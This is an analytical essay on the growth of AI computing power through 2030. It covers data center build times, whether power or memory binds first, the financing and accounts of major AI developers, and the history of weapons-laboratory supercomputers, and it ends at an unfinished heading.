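The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from permits or satellite images of cleared land. It assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling and power equipment is still missing.

The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year, because computing power per watt has also improved about 1.4-fold a year. Companies plan to continue at a similar pace. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data center project, had 0.3 gigawatts running in Texas in April 2026 and should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029.

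Ganglani reports that investors in 2026 worried about bottlenecks in data center construction. These bottlenecks affect when chips start running more than how many manufacturers can sell, at least until buyers have so many uninstalled chips that they stop ordering.

### How Epoch AI's 2024 forecast has held up

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI used a similar supply check to estimate the largest training run possible by 2030. For each constraint, the researchers projected the total supply, estimated the share one developer could get (10 to 40 percent for power and chips), and assumed a run of two to nine months.

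| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

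Epoch AI concluded in "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible, and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips.

Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1, whose 16,000 H100s needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the work done per watt, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts, or roughly 200 times what Llama 3.1 used.

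So far, the record for training compute has grown about as fast as they assumed. If it had grown fourfold a year from Llama 3.1 in mid-2024, it would have reached about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 was far above this trend in 2025, which is one reason growth since then looks so slow.

The power forecast was too low. It put AI data centers in North America at 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 30 gigawatts in 2030. That is growth of 47 percent a year, which would have meant 6.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The worldwide total had reached 30 gigawatts by then, so if half of it was in the US, actual capacity there was about 15 gigawatts. The two counts treat cooling and other overhead differently, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

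Chips also look more plentiful than expected. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so if one developer can get a fifth of the supply, the world needs 100 million. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 100 million in late 2027. Even if the memory shortage cut growth to 1.6-fold, the total would pass 100 million in the first half of 2029.

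Training data could become scarce around the end of the decade. The indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's needs about 56 trillion. The number of tokens needed grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every year and would reach 500 trillion in late 2029. Images and video could roughly double the supply. Developers can also have models generate training data, which works best where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI estimated that generating the data might take about as much compute as training on it.

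Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts each. Pilz and colleagues projected that, if the trend in AI supercomputers continues, a single machine in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

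GPT-6 Astra's training run probably drew about 0.3 gigawatts. It used about 100,000 chips that need about 1,200 watts each, and the chips account for about 40 percent of the power in an AI data center. The power needed for frontier runs has been doubling every year. At that rate it would reach 4.8 gigawatts in September 2030, near the bottom of the range.

### Training one model at several sites

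A developer can draw this power from several local grids by training the model at sites in different cities. Each site processes a share of every batch of text, and the sites exchange their corrections to the model once per step.

The distance between data centers adds little delay to training. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber linking major US data centers. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around the loop, and each update requires two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per update, that allows a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the size Epoch AI expected by 2030.

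The amount of data is a bigger problem. For a model with 16 trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each, the sites must send 2.6 × 10¹⁴ bits per update. A single high-end switch from 2024 would take five seconds to transmit them, which would limit a 300-day run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But companies can lay more fiber and run many switches in parallel. Epoch AI expected links to be about 80 to 400 times as fast by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

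In October 2025, Epoch AI published a design for a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Each site would need about 0.8 gigawatts, roughly what the largest sites draw today. Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they train this way, presumably because a single site is simpler to run. Training at several sites helps a developer get around a weak local grid but does not reduce the total electricity AI needs.

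### Whether longer lead times will slow growth

In 2025, Edelman and Ho argued that growth in computing power would soon slow, even if no input ran out, because larger projects take longer to complete.

| What a developer has to do | Investment | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
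| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From the first row to the last, the investment grows about ten-thousandfold and the wait grows by four to five years, so each tenfold increase adds about a year. Edelman and Ho expect investors to raise spending about tenfold at a time and to check the returns from each step before paying for the next, so longer projects mean longer pauses between steps. In mid-2025, OpenAI was using about $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Edelman and Ho estimate that the longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

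That five-year delay seems too long even on their own assumptions. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, so if the first step adds one year and the second adds two, the total delay is at most three years. Elsewhere in the essay they imply that each step adds about eight months and say that four months is plausible, which would shorten the delay further.

Companies have also built faster than the table suggests. Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale data centers can take two years or less. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects that it will take the record in January 2028, about three years after the site first appears in its data. TSMC said in October 2026 that it had decided to build another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan and would start production there in the first half of 2028. That is less than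 two years, compared with four to five in the table, but TSMC is adding to an existing complex, and Edelman and Ho were thinking partly of American permits.

The expected pause in the single-site record after Colossus 2 supports them better. The next sites on Epoch AI's list are Google's Goodnight, which should reach 2 million in October 2027, and QTS Cedar Rapids, which should reach 3.5 million a month later. An owner who wanted to fill the gap would have had to start a bigger site by about 2025. But this is only one gap, and records in a series this short would be unevenly spaced even if lead times never changed.

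Buyers are also committing to each step before they see returns from the last one. Memory customers are signing contracts for 2028, and TSMC is building factories for chips that nobody has ordered in detail yet. When the stages overlap, longer lead times delay growth much less. But mistakes become more expensive, because companies commit the money years before they know how much computing power they can profitably use.

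### Whether power or memory will bind first

Researchers have disagreed about which input will hold AI back. In 2024, Epoch AI expected it to be electricity. In 2025, Pilz and colleagues thought companies could probably get the chips and the money but might run short of electricity by 2030. In December 2025, four Epoch AI researchers argued that electricity was less of a bottleneck than people thought.

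The argument that electricity will limit the growth of computing power rests on the grid. A company cannot avoid a ten-year wait for a transmission line by spending more, and few industrial sites have ever needed more than a gigawatt. Gas plants need pipelines, which often meet political opposition, and the largest cloud companies have promised to become carbon neutral by 2030.

Electricity has many suppliers and many substitutes. A developer can use gas, solar panels, an old nuclear plant, or coal plants that run at only half capacity. It can also pay far more than other customers. Powering an H100 for five years costs about a tenth as much as the chip itself, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by only about 9 percent. Advanced wafers and high-bandwidth memory have no such alternatives, and they come from a handful of companies that need about two years to expand.

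In 2026 the evidence favored the second view. If power had been the tighter limit, buyers would have had chips they could not plug in and would have cut their orders, and memory makers could not have earned 80 percent margins. Memory will very likely remain the scarcest input through 2027, followed closely by 3-nanometre wafers.

Whether electricity becomes the main limit in 2028 or later depends on how severe the memory shortage is. If chip makers somehow keep growing sales 2.5-fold a year, AI will need a record amount of new US power in 2028, and electricity could well become the main limit. If the memory shortage holds growth to 1.6-fold a year, demand for electricity grows only about 14 percent a year, and power companies can probably keep up. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still considers growth on trend to 2030 feasible, but counts shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons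 it might not happen.

### Finding the binding input for a given year

A forecaster can work out which input will bind in a particular year as follows, here for 2028.

1. **Convert the growth rate into quantities.** For computing power to grow 2.5-fold from 2027 to 2028, the industry needs about 1.7 times as many wafers and packages, 1.8 times as much electricity, and up to 2.5 times as much memory.
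2. **Count back by the lead time.** To add supply at the start of 2028, a manufacturer had to begin a memory factory or order lithography machines by about the start of 2026. A gas plant can start somewhat later. A US power station that relies on the grid had to join the connection queue in about 2023. Announcements made after these dates affect later years.
3. **Compare supply with need.** Add up the capacity that will be ready in time, subtract what other users will keep, and divide by the quantity from the first step. The input with the lowest ratio binds. For memory and power, other users matter a great deal, because AI can outbid many of them.
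4. **Look for signs in the market.** The binding input usually has rising prices, long contracts and customers who offer to pay for new factories. Chips waiting in warehouses point to power or construction, while finished buildings standing empty point to chips or memory.
5. **Recalculate with the lower growth rate.** If memory allows only 1.6-fold growth, use that figure for wafers and electricity as well. Otherwise the forecast will show several shortages at once when only one of them would occur.

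## Checking whether the money can keep growing

For the computing power sold to keep growing 2.5-fold a year while price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, spending must grow about 1.68-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capital expenditure on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Growing 1.68-fold a year, it would reach about $8 trillion after four years (a quarter of the present US economy), $13 trillion after five, and more than the output of the whole world within ten.

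Spending probably has to grow slightly faster than 1.49-fold a year, because that figure covers only chips. A developer also pays for buildings and power equipment, which have to grow about 1.8-fold a year to keep up with electricity demand.

### What would loosen the limit

Faster gains in price-performance would help most. The table assumes that spending starts at $1 trillion a year and that computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold. The first and third rows use the two ends of Epoch AI's interval for price-performance. Amounts are in today's dollars.

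| Growth in price-performance per year | Growth in spending needed per year | Spending after 5 years | Spending after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 1.84 | $21 trillion | $440 trillion |
| 1.49 | 1.68 | $13 trillion | $177 trillion |
| 1.66 | 1.51 | $8 trillion | $60 trillion |
| 2 | 1.25 | $3 trillion | $9 trillion |

Only the last row looks affordable for a decade, and price-performance has lately improved that fast only during the move to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

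Faster economic growth would prolong the rise in AI spending less than one might expect. Suppose investors will put at most 10 percent of world output into AI. If the world economy grows 3 percent a year, spending reaches that ceiling in about five years. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, which would be extraordinary, spending reaches the ceiling only about nine months later. The economy would have to grow about 30 percent a year to delay that until the ninth year.

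The problem is harder for the leading developers. Once OpenAI can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, its compute can keep quadrupling every year only if the world's AI spending more than doubles every year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

A shortage of parts would delay the financial limit. If scarce memory held growth in computing power to 1.6-fold, spending would have to rise only 7 percent a year, though the shortage would also raise prices.

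### What the largest buyers spend and earn

So far, spending has grown fast enough. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, up from about $250 billion in 2024. That would be growth of about 1.7-fold a year, almost exactly the rate the calculation requires.

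The latest year's increase in spending may have bought less computing power than it should have. If purchases of computing power grew 2.5-fold while capital expenditure rose 84 percent, each dollar bought only 1.36 times as much as the year before. More expensive memory could explain some of that, but capital expenditure also includes buildings and non-AI equipment.

The companies funded this growth by spending a rising share of the cash their businesses bring in. In the third quarter, three of the four had negative free cash flow, which is the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, as Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) reported from their accounts.

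| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Google (Alphabet) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Some of these figures reflect unusual events. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion fine to the European Union and built up a stock of its own AI chips to sell. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned because some outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Even so, the four companies together spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in.

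A company can go from spending half its operating cash flow to spending all of it only once. After that, its investment can grow only as fast as its cash flow unless it raises money elsewhere. The four companies' operations generate roughly $180 billion in cash a quarter. If that rose by 25% over the next year while spending grew 1.68-fold, the shortfall would grow from $26 billion a quarter to about $125 billion. The credit rating agency S&P expects a group of six large companies (these four, Oracle and SpaceX) to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and does not expect a recovery until 2029.

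The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took in about $110 billion in the third quarter, roughly 56 percent more than a year earlier. Microsoft also has $677 billion of signed contracts that it has yet to fulfil. But cloud revenue is growing more slowly than capital expenditure, which concerns investors. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 percent after its results, their largest one-day fall ever, even though its cloud revenue had doubled.

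### Anthropic's accounts

Cloud companies rent out much of the hardware they buy, so their spending depends on what their customers can pay. One such customer, Anthropic, published its accounts in October 2026 in the prospectus for its stock market listing. It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter and took in $11.6 billion in revenue (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Its compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). That leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter, so spending rose by two thirds from one quarter to the next.

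Revenue has grown much faster than that. Parekh (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Over the last year of that period, compute costs grew fourfold and revenue nearly fifteenfold. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in that second quarter. Its reported loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year came almost entirely from accounting rules on notes that investors can convert into shares, and it used no cash.

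Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter. In the third, it rose 45 percent to $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The company told investors to expect slower growth as the business gets larger.

Anthropic is counting on much more revenue. Including leases, it has committed about $800 billion to future compute, equal to twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. (Lower totals in the press, such as $542 billion to $567 billion, leave out some of the leases.) In June, its customers had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. About 80 percent of revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can stop with little or no notice, as Herrera and Kahn (2026) explain in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic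 is offering discounts to customers who sign for several years.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That averages $12.5 billion a quarter, more than its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion.

Its adjusted operating loss for that quarter was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Revenue grew faster than the loss, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. Some reports put the loss at $13.5 billion for the same quarter because they include $2.6 billion of pay in shares.

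Revenue comparisons with Anthropic make OpenAI look somewhat smaller than it is. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, at least for a while. At the end of November its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion. That was the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's target, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. People close to the company partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which it released in November. Two months is a short time, though, and revenue had grown by nearly half in the previous quarter.

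OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80 percent more than it planned, and another $40 billion in 2027. It has cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by early November, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026).

OpenAI will not run out of money soon. It held more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, enough for about three years at that rate. But it has also promised to buy about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). Spread evenly over four years, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its annualized revenue. OpenAI must start growing its revenue quickly again, raise far more money than it is now struggling to raise, or renegotiate its commitments.

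### How lenders and suppliers pay for the chips

A developer does not need the full price of its hardware in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic got nearly $50 billion of hardware and buildings with other people's money. Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the plan in November 2025.

The larger part is $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Investors lend to a company set up only for this deal, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips. Broadcom, which profits from every TPU sold, has promised to cover most of the lenders' remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders release the money in about sixteen stages as the chips arrive, so they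 never lend much more than the cost of the hardware they could seize.

The interest rates show how lenders judge the risk. Most of the debt with Broadcom's guarantee pays 5.75 percent, while the last $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee, pays 8.5 percent. The guarantee explains only part of that 2.75-point difference, because the lenders without it are also repaid last. On the $24 billion that pays 5.75 percent, the guarantee and priority in repayment together save up to $660 million a year in interest.

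The buildings are financed in a similar way. Developers at five sites borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. They rent the data centers to Fluidstack, a company that supplies Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders still charge 7.75 percent interest at one site, perhaps because construction could run late.

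Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Lenders accepted a young company's promise to pay, some without a guarantee, and committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue took off in 2026. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's prices, the chips alone would cost nearly $700 billion.

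### How far that argument reaches

Epoch AI is probably right about 2026 and 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic each had about $130 billion in cash by the middle of the year or soon after. Anthropic then raised another $81 billion in its November listing, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Memory makers still cannot fill their orders, which suggests that their customers are not short of money.

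The case is weaker evidence about later years. Fifty billion dollars would cover less than three weeks of the world's current AI spending, and lenders provided it to the fastest-growing company in the industry. A guarantee also only moves the risk to another company. If Anthropic could not pay its leases, demand for AI would probably have fallen everywhere. Secondhand chips would then be worth little, and Google and Broadcom would be losing sales just when they had to honor their guarantees.

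Orders may also exaggerate demand. Forss (2026), in *The AI infrastructure paradox*, warns of over-ordering and calls announced demand a poor guide to durable investment. During a shortage, a buyer that expects to get only part of its order has a reason to order more than it needs. Rival developers may each reserve enough compute to serve the same customers. TSMC cannot easily tell such orders from ones that reflect real demand, and it is building factories to fill them.

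The cloud companies' backlogs have a related weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised to spend about $1.5 trillion, but their combined revenue is running at less than $120 billion a year. A cloud company that counts these promises as future income and builds data centers on that basis depends on both developers continuing to grow very fast.

### How revenue, expectations and spending feed one another

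Revenue pays for only part of the growth in compute. Investors pay for the rest because current revenue leads them to expect much more later. With more compute, a developer can train better models and serve more customers, which raises revenue again. Anthropic went through this cycle in the first half of 2026, when its revenue grew about fourteenfold from a year earlier and it raised $110.8 billion from investors.

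Some of the money goes in a circle. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, sell it compute and buy its models. An investment that comes back as cloud revenue makes the cloud company's growth look stronger, which helps justify its next data center. The arrangement works as long as customers outside the circle bring in enough money.

The cycle also runs in reverse. After reports of OpenAI's stall, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12 percent in a day. Nvidia fell 8 percent, though its chief executive had also just faced a difficult US Senate hearing. Companies whose shares have fallen find it harder to raise money for chips, and developers with fewer chips have less to sell. OpenAI's customers may have moved to its rivals, in which case total demand for compute has hardly changed. A stall at both OpenAI and Anthropic would be much more serious.

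### What a fall in investment would do

If investment falls, fewer new chips will be made, but existing ones will keep running. If a developer goes bankrupt, its creditors will sell or rent out its chips, because a chip, once bought, is worth running whenever it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost.

The stock of computing power would therefore keep growing, but more slowly. The table assumes that sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year, that price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, and that no chips wear out.

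| Spending | Growth of the stock in the first year | Growth in the fifth year | Total growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps growing 1.68-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 98-fold |
| stays level | 1.9-fold | 1.5-fold | 13-fold |
| halves, then stays level | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 7-fold |

If spending halved, the world would still have seven times as much computing power after five years, but that is a fourteenth of what the trend would give. The trend depends far more on growth in spending than on its level. Epoch AI also expects no sudden halt, since chips would still improve and companies could keep training models with a fixed amount of compute.

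A slump would change these numbers in two ways. Chip and memory makers, which now earn very high profits, would have to cut prices, so each dollar would buy more for a while. They would also stop starting new factories, though those already under construction would still open and add to the glut. A later recovery would then have to wait about two years for more factories to be built.

Spending may also not stay level for long, because depreciation would keep rising. Depreciation is the share of an asset's cost that a company subtracts from its profit each year. Suppose hardware lasts five years. While spending grows 1.68-fold a year, earlier purchases are much smaller than current ones, so depreciation is only about 46 percent of current spending, or $460 billion on $1 trillion. If spending then stayed at $1 trillion, depreciation would reach $1 trillion within four years. Companies would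 need more than twice as much income to cover it, without the rapid growth in computing power that had brought in new customers. Those that could not earn enough would probably cut their spending.

### Figures that would show a turn early

Reported capital expenditure shows changes late, because companies are often paying for things they ordered a year or more before. Annualized revenue shows them sooner but is unreliable. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI gave a figure $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month earlier. The following figures are more useful, starting with those that would probably move first.

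| Figure | Level in 2026 | What would suggest a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rent of AI chips | up about 30 percent by May | a fall that no new generation of chips explains |
| Interest on chip loans without a supplier's guarantee | 8.5 percent | a sharp rise, or lenders refusing such loans |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | about $2.07 at Anthropic | a fall lasting several quarters |
| Plans of the four largest buyers for the next year | $720–740 billion for 2026 | less than about $1.2 trillion for 2027 |

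The $1.2 trillion is this year's planned spending multiplied by 1.68. Yicai reports that the industry expects to spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027, and Amazon has said it will spend significantly more than in 2026.

A forecaster also has to ask why a figure moved, because a spending cut caused by late suppliers is weaker evidence of a decline than one caused by customers no longer renting the chips. The four companies' plans leave $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter of 2026, hardly more than they spent in the third. Microsoft has cut its plan for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late, and it expects its cloud business to grow slightly faster next quarter.

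## Comparing the hardware of weapons laboratories, companies and universities

Companies now buy most of the world's AI hardware. In the late 1990s, the fastest computers belonged to US nuclear weapons laboratories, and AI researchers did much of their work on personal computers. The groups are hard to compare because owners publish prices, speeds and power figures that measure different things.

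### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses the purchase price, the speed in the same number format, the power draw and the share of time available for AI work. Speed is the hardest of these to compare. Published speeds for El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, the fastest US weapons machine, differ by a factor of 24. It performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on Linpack, the 64-bit test behind the TOP500 ranking. On HPL-MxP, which does much of the work at lower precision and then refines the answer to the same accuracy, it reaches 1.67 × 10¹⁹, according to TOP500. Its theoretical peak at 16 bits is about 4.4 × 10¹⁹, based on Pilz and colleagues' estimate that it has 22 percent of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

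Colossus has a 16-bit peak of 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is 4.5 times El Capitan's peak in the same format. Comparing it with El Capitan's Linpack result, which is measured in 64-bit arithmetic, gives a misleading ratio of 110.

The choice of test also changes the ranking. China's LineShine leads on Linpack but came fourth on HPL-MxP in June 2026, at less than half El Capitan's speed. SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, ranked only 21st on Linpack. LineShine is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on that test but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP. AI chips have special circuits for short number formats, and Linpack does not measure the speed of those circuits.

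TOP500 also omits most of the largest AI machines. Companies have little reason to submit them, since running the test interrupts paying work and competitors can learn from the result what the company owns. Microsoft's Eagle is the only machine in the top ten from a leading AI or cloud company. Its core count implies that it has 14,400 H100s, about 1 percent of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and US sanctions. LineShine, "a previously unlisted system", then debuted in first place (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). Some American academic institutions also don't submit machines, including the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois (The Next Platform, 2025).

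Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the record low number of new machines on the November 2026 list to new hardware going to AI data centers. That is plausible, but submission is voluntary, so the number would also fall if more owners stopped submitting their machines.

Prices can cover different things. The Energy Department awarded IBM $85 million in 1998 for ASCI White, another Livermore machine, but ended up spending $110 million. The additional $25 million paid for two years of maintenance and extra memory and disks, according to Route Fifty's *Lab's speedster paces at a rate of 12.3 TFLOPS* (2000). Public buyers also often get bigger discounts, and outsiders usually have to estimate what companies paid. Pilz and colleagues expect their cost figures to be within a factor of three of the truth 90 percent of the time. By those figures, El Capitan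 provided 2.6 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as Colossus, but discounts and estimation errors could explain the whole difference.

Power figures are also hard to compare. TOP500 lists 30 megawatts for El Capitan, which is what the machine draws during the test. The 300 megawatts that Pilz and colleagues give for Colossus is the peak for the whole site, including cooling.

The share of a machine's time open to AI work matters most for public machines, and owners seldom publish it. El Capitan has the computing power of about 44,000 H100s. If Livermore gave a tenth of the machine's time to AI, researchers there would have the equivalent of about 4,400 H100s.

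Units are worth checking even in good sources. TOP500's June 2026 summary labels a column of petaflops as teraflops, which makes every machine look a thousand times too slow. A footnote by Pilz and colleagues gives Oak Ridge's Summit ten times its actual speed, though their table has the right figure. Readers can catch both mistakes by checking other numbers in the same document.

### Why weapons laboratories bought the fastest machines

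President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. The Department of Energy's *Peña Calls for Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998) explains that his support depended on safeguards, including the department's ability to keep the country's nuclear weapons safe and reliable without underground tests. The secretaries of energy and defense had to certify this every year. Without tests, the laboratories had to calculate how aging parts would behave.

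Those calculations needed much faster computers. The department started the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to make supercomputers a thousand times faster, with more than $900 million for its first five years, according to Nextgov's *IBM snares $93M ASCI pact for machine at Livermore* (1996). In an early calculation on the first machine, ASCI Red, scientists divided a weapon and its surroundings into 100 million cells to study whether the weapon's parts would do their job before the shock of impact destroyed them. Until then, nobody had enough computer memory to model this in three dimensions in such detail, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*. The laboratories also wanted to simulate accidents, such as a plane crash followed by a fuel fire.

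Bostrom cites two of the machines that followed. The $94 million computer in his 1997 text is Blue Pacific, and the $85 million computer in his 1998 postscript is ASCI White. *Blue Pacific adds power to Energy supercomputing* (Daukantas, 1999) gives Blue Pacific's theoretical peak, and eWeek's *IBM Supercomputers Built to Order for DOE* gives the combined figures for ASCI Purple and Blue Gene/L. Prices are in the dollars of the time.

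| Machine | Year | Price | Peak speed at 64 bits (operations per second) | Price per trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | 1997 | $55 million | 1.8 × 10¹² | $31 million |
| Blue Pacific | 1999 | $94 million | 3.9 × 10¹² | $24 million |
| ASCI White | 2000 | $110 million | 1.2 × 10¹³ | $9 million |
| ASCI Purple and Blue Gene/L | 2005 | $290 million for both | 4.6 × 10¹⁴ together | $630,000 |
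| El Capitan | 2024 | $600 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | $213 |

Peak speed rose about 730,000-fold from Blue Pacific to El Capitan, while the price rose only 6.4-fold, or a little more than threefold after inflation. The laboratories got nearly all of their growth from cheaper computing rather than bigger budgets. Forecasters could project the speed of these machines from price-performance alone, which is one reason the forecasts of the 1990s worked so well for supercomputers.

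Bostrom inferred from Blue Pacific's price that "even massive extra funding" would raise computing power only modestly in the short term. That was true of the budgets anyone was then considering. Colossus cost about $7 billion, nearly 40 times Blue Pacific's inflation-adjusted price. An equivalent budget in the late 1990s would have bought more than five doublings of speed, or five to eight years of progress at the rates Bostrom used. To reach that speed, engineers would have had to make about 220,000 processors work together, roughly the number of chips in Colossus.

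### The Energy Department's machines in 2026

The next weapons supercomputer is Mission, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. It should replace Crossroads in 2027 and will run only classified calculations, according to the laboratory. Its manufacturer, HPE, promises four times the performance of its predecessor. A companion machine, Vision, will do unclassified research, including AI work. Both will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

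Los Alamos National Laboratory expected test hardware in the summer of 2026 and the first part of Mission, a two-rack system called Starlight, later that year. It plans to install the rest of Mission and Vision in 2027 and 2028. Vision will probably matter more for AI because Mission is classified and outside researchers cannot use it.

In the 1990s, the weapons program paid computer makers to build machines that nobody else would have ordered. Now it buys versions of chips that manufacturers design mainly for AI companies. By late 2025, Nvidia had won seven Energy Department supercomputer contracts and AMD had just announced two more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory*. The weapons program has also worked with Amazon to set up a cloud system for secret nuclear weapons data, which NNSA (2026) announced in June.

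The Department of Energy's largest AI program is the Genesis Mission. In July, Burt (2026) reported its $5 billion in launch funding in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan capital expenditure of about $2 billion a day in 2026, so even if the program spent all $5 billion on hardware, that would equal two and a half days of their spending.

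### The armed forces' own hardware

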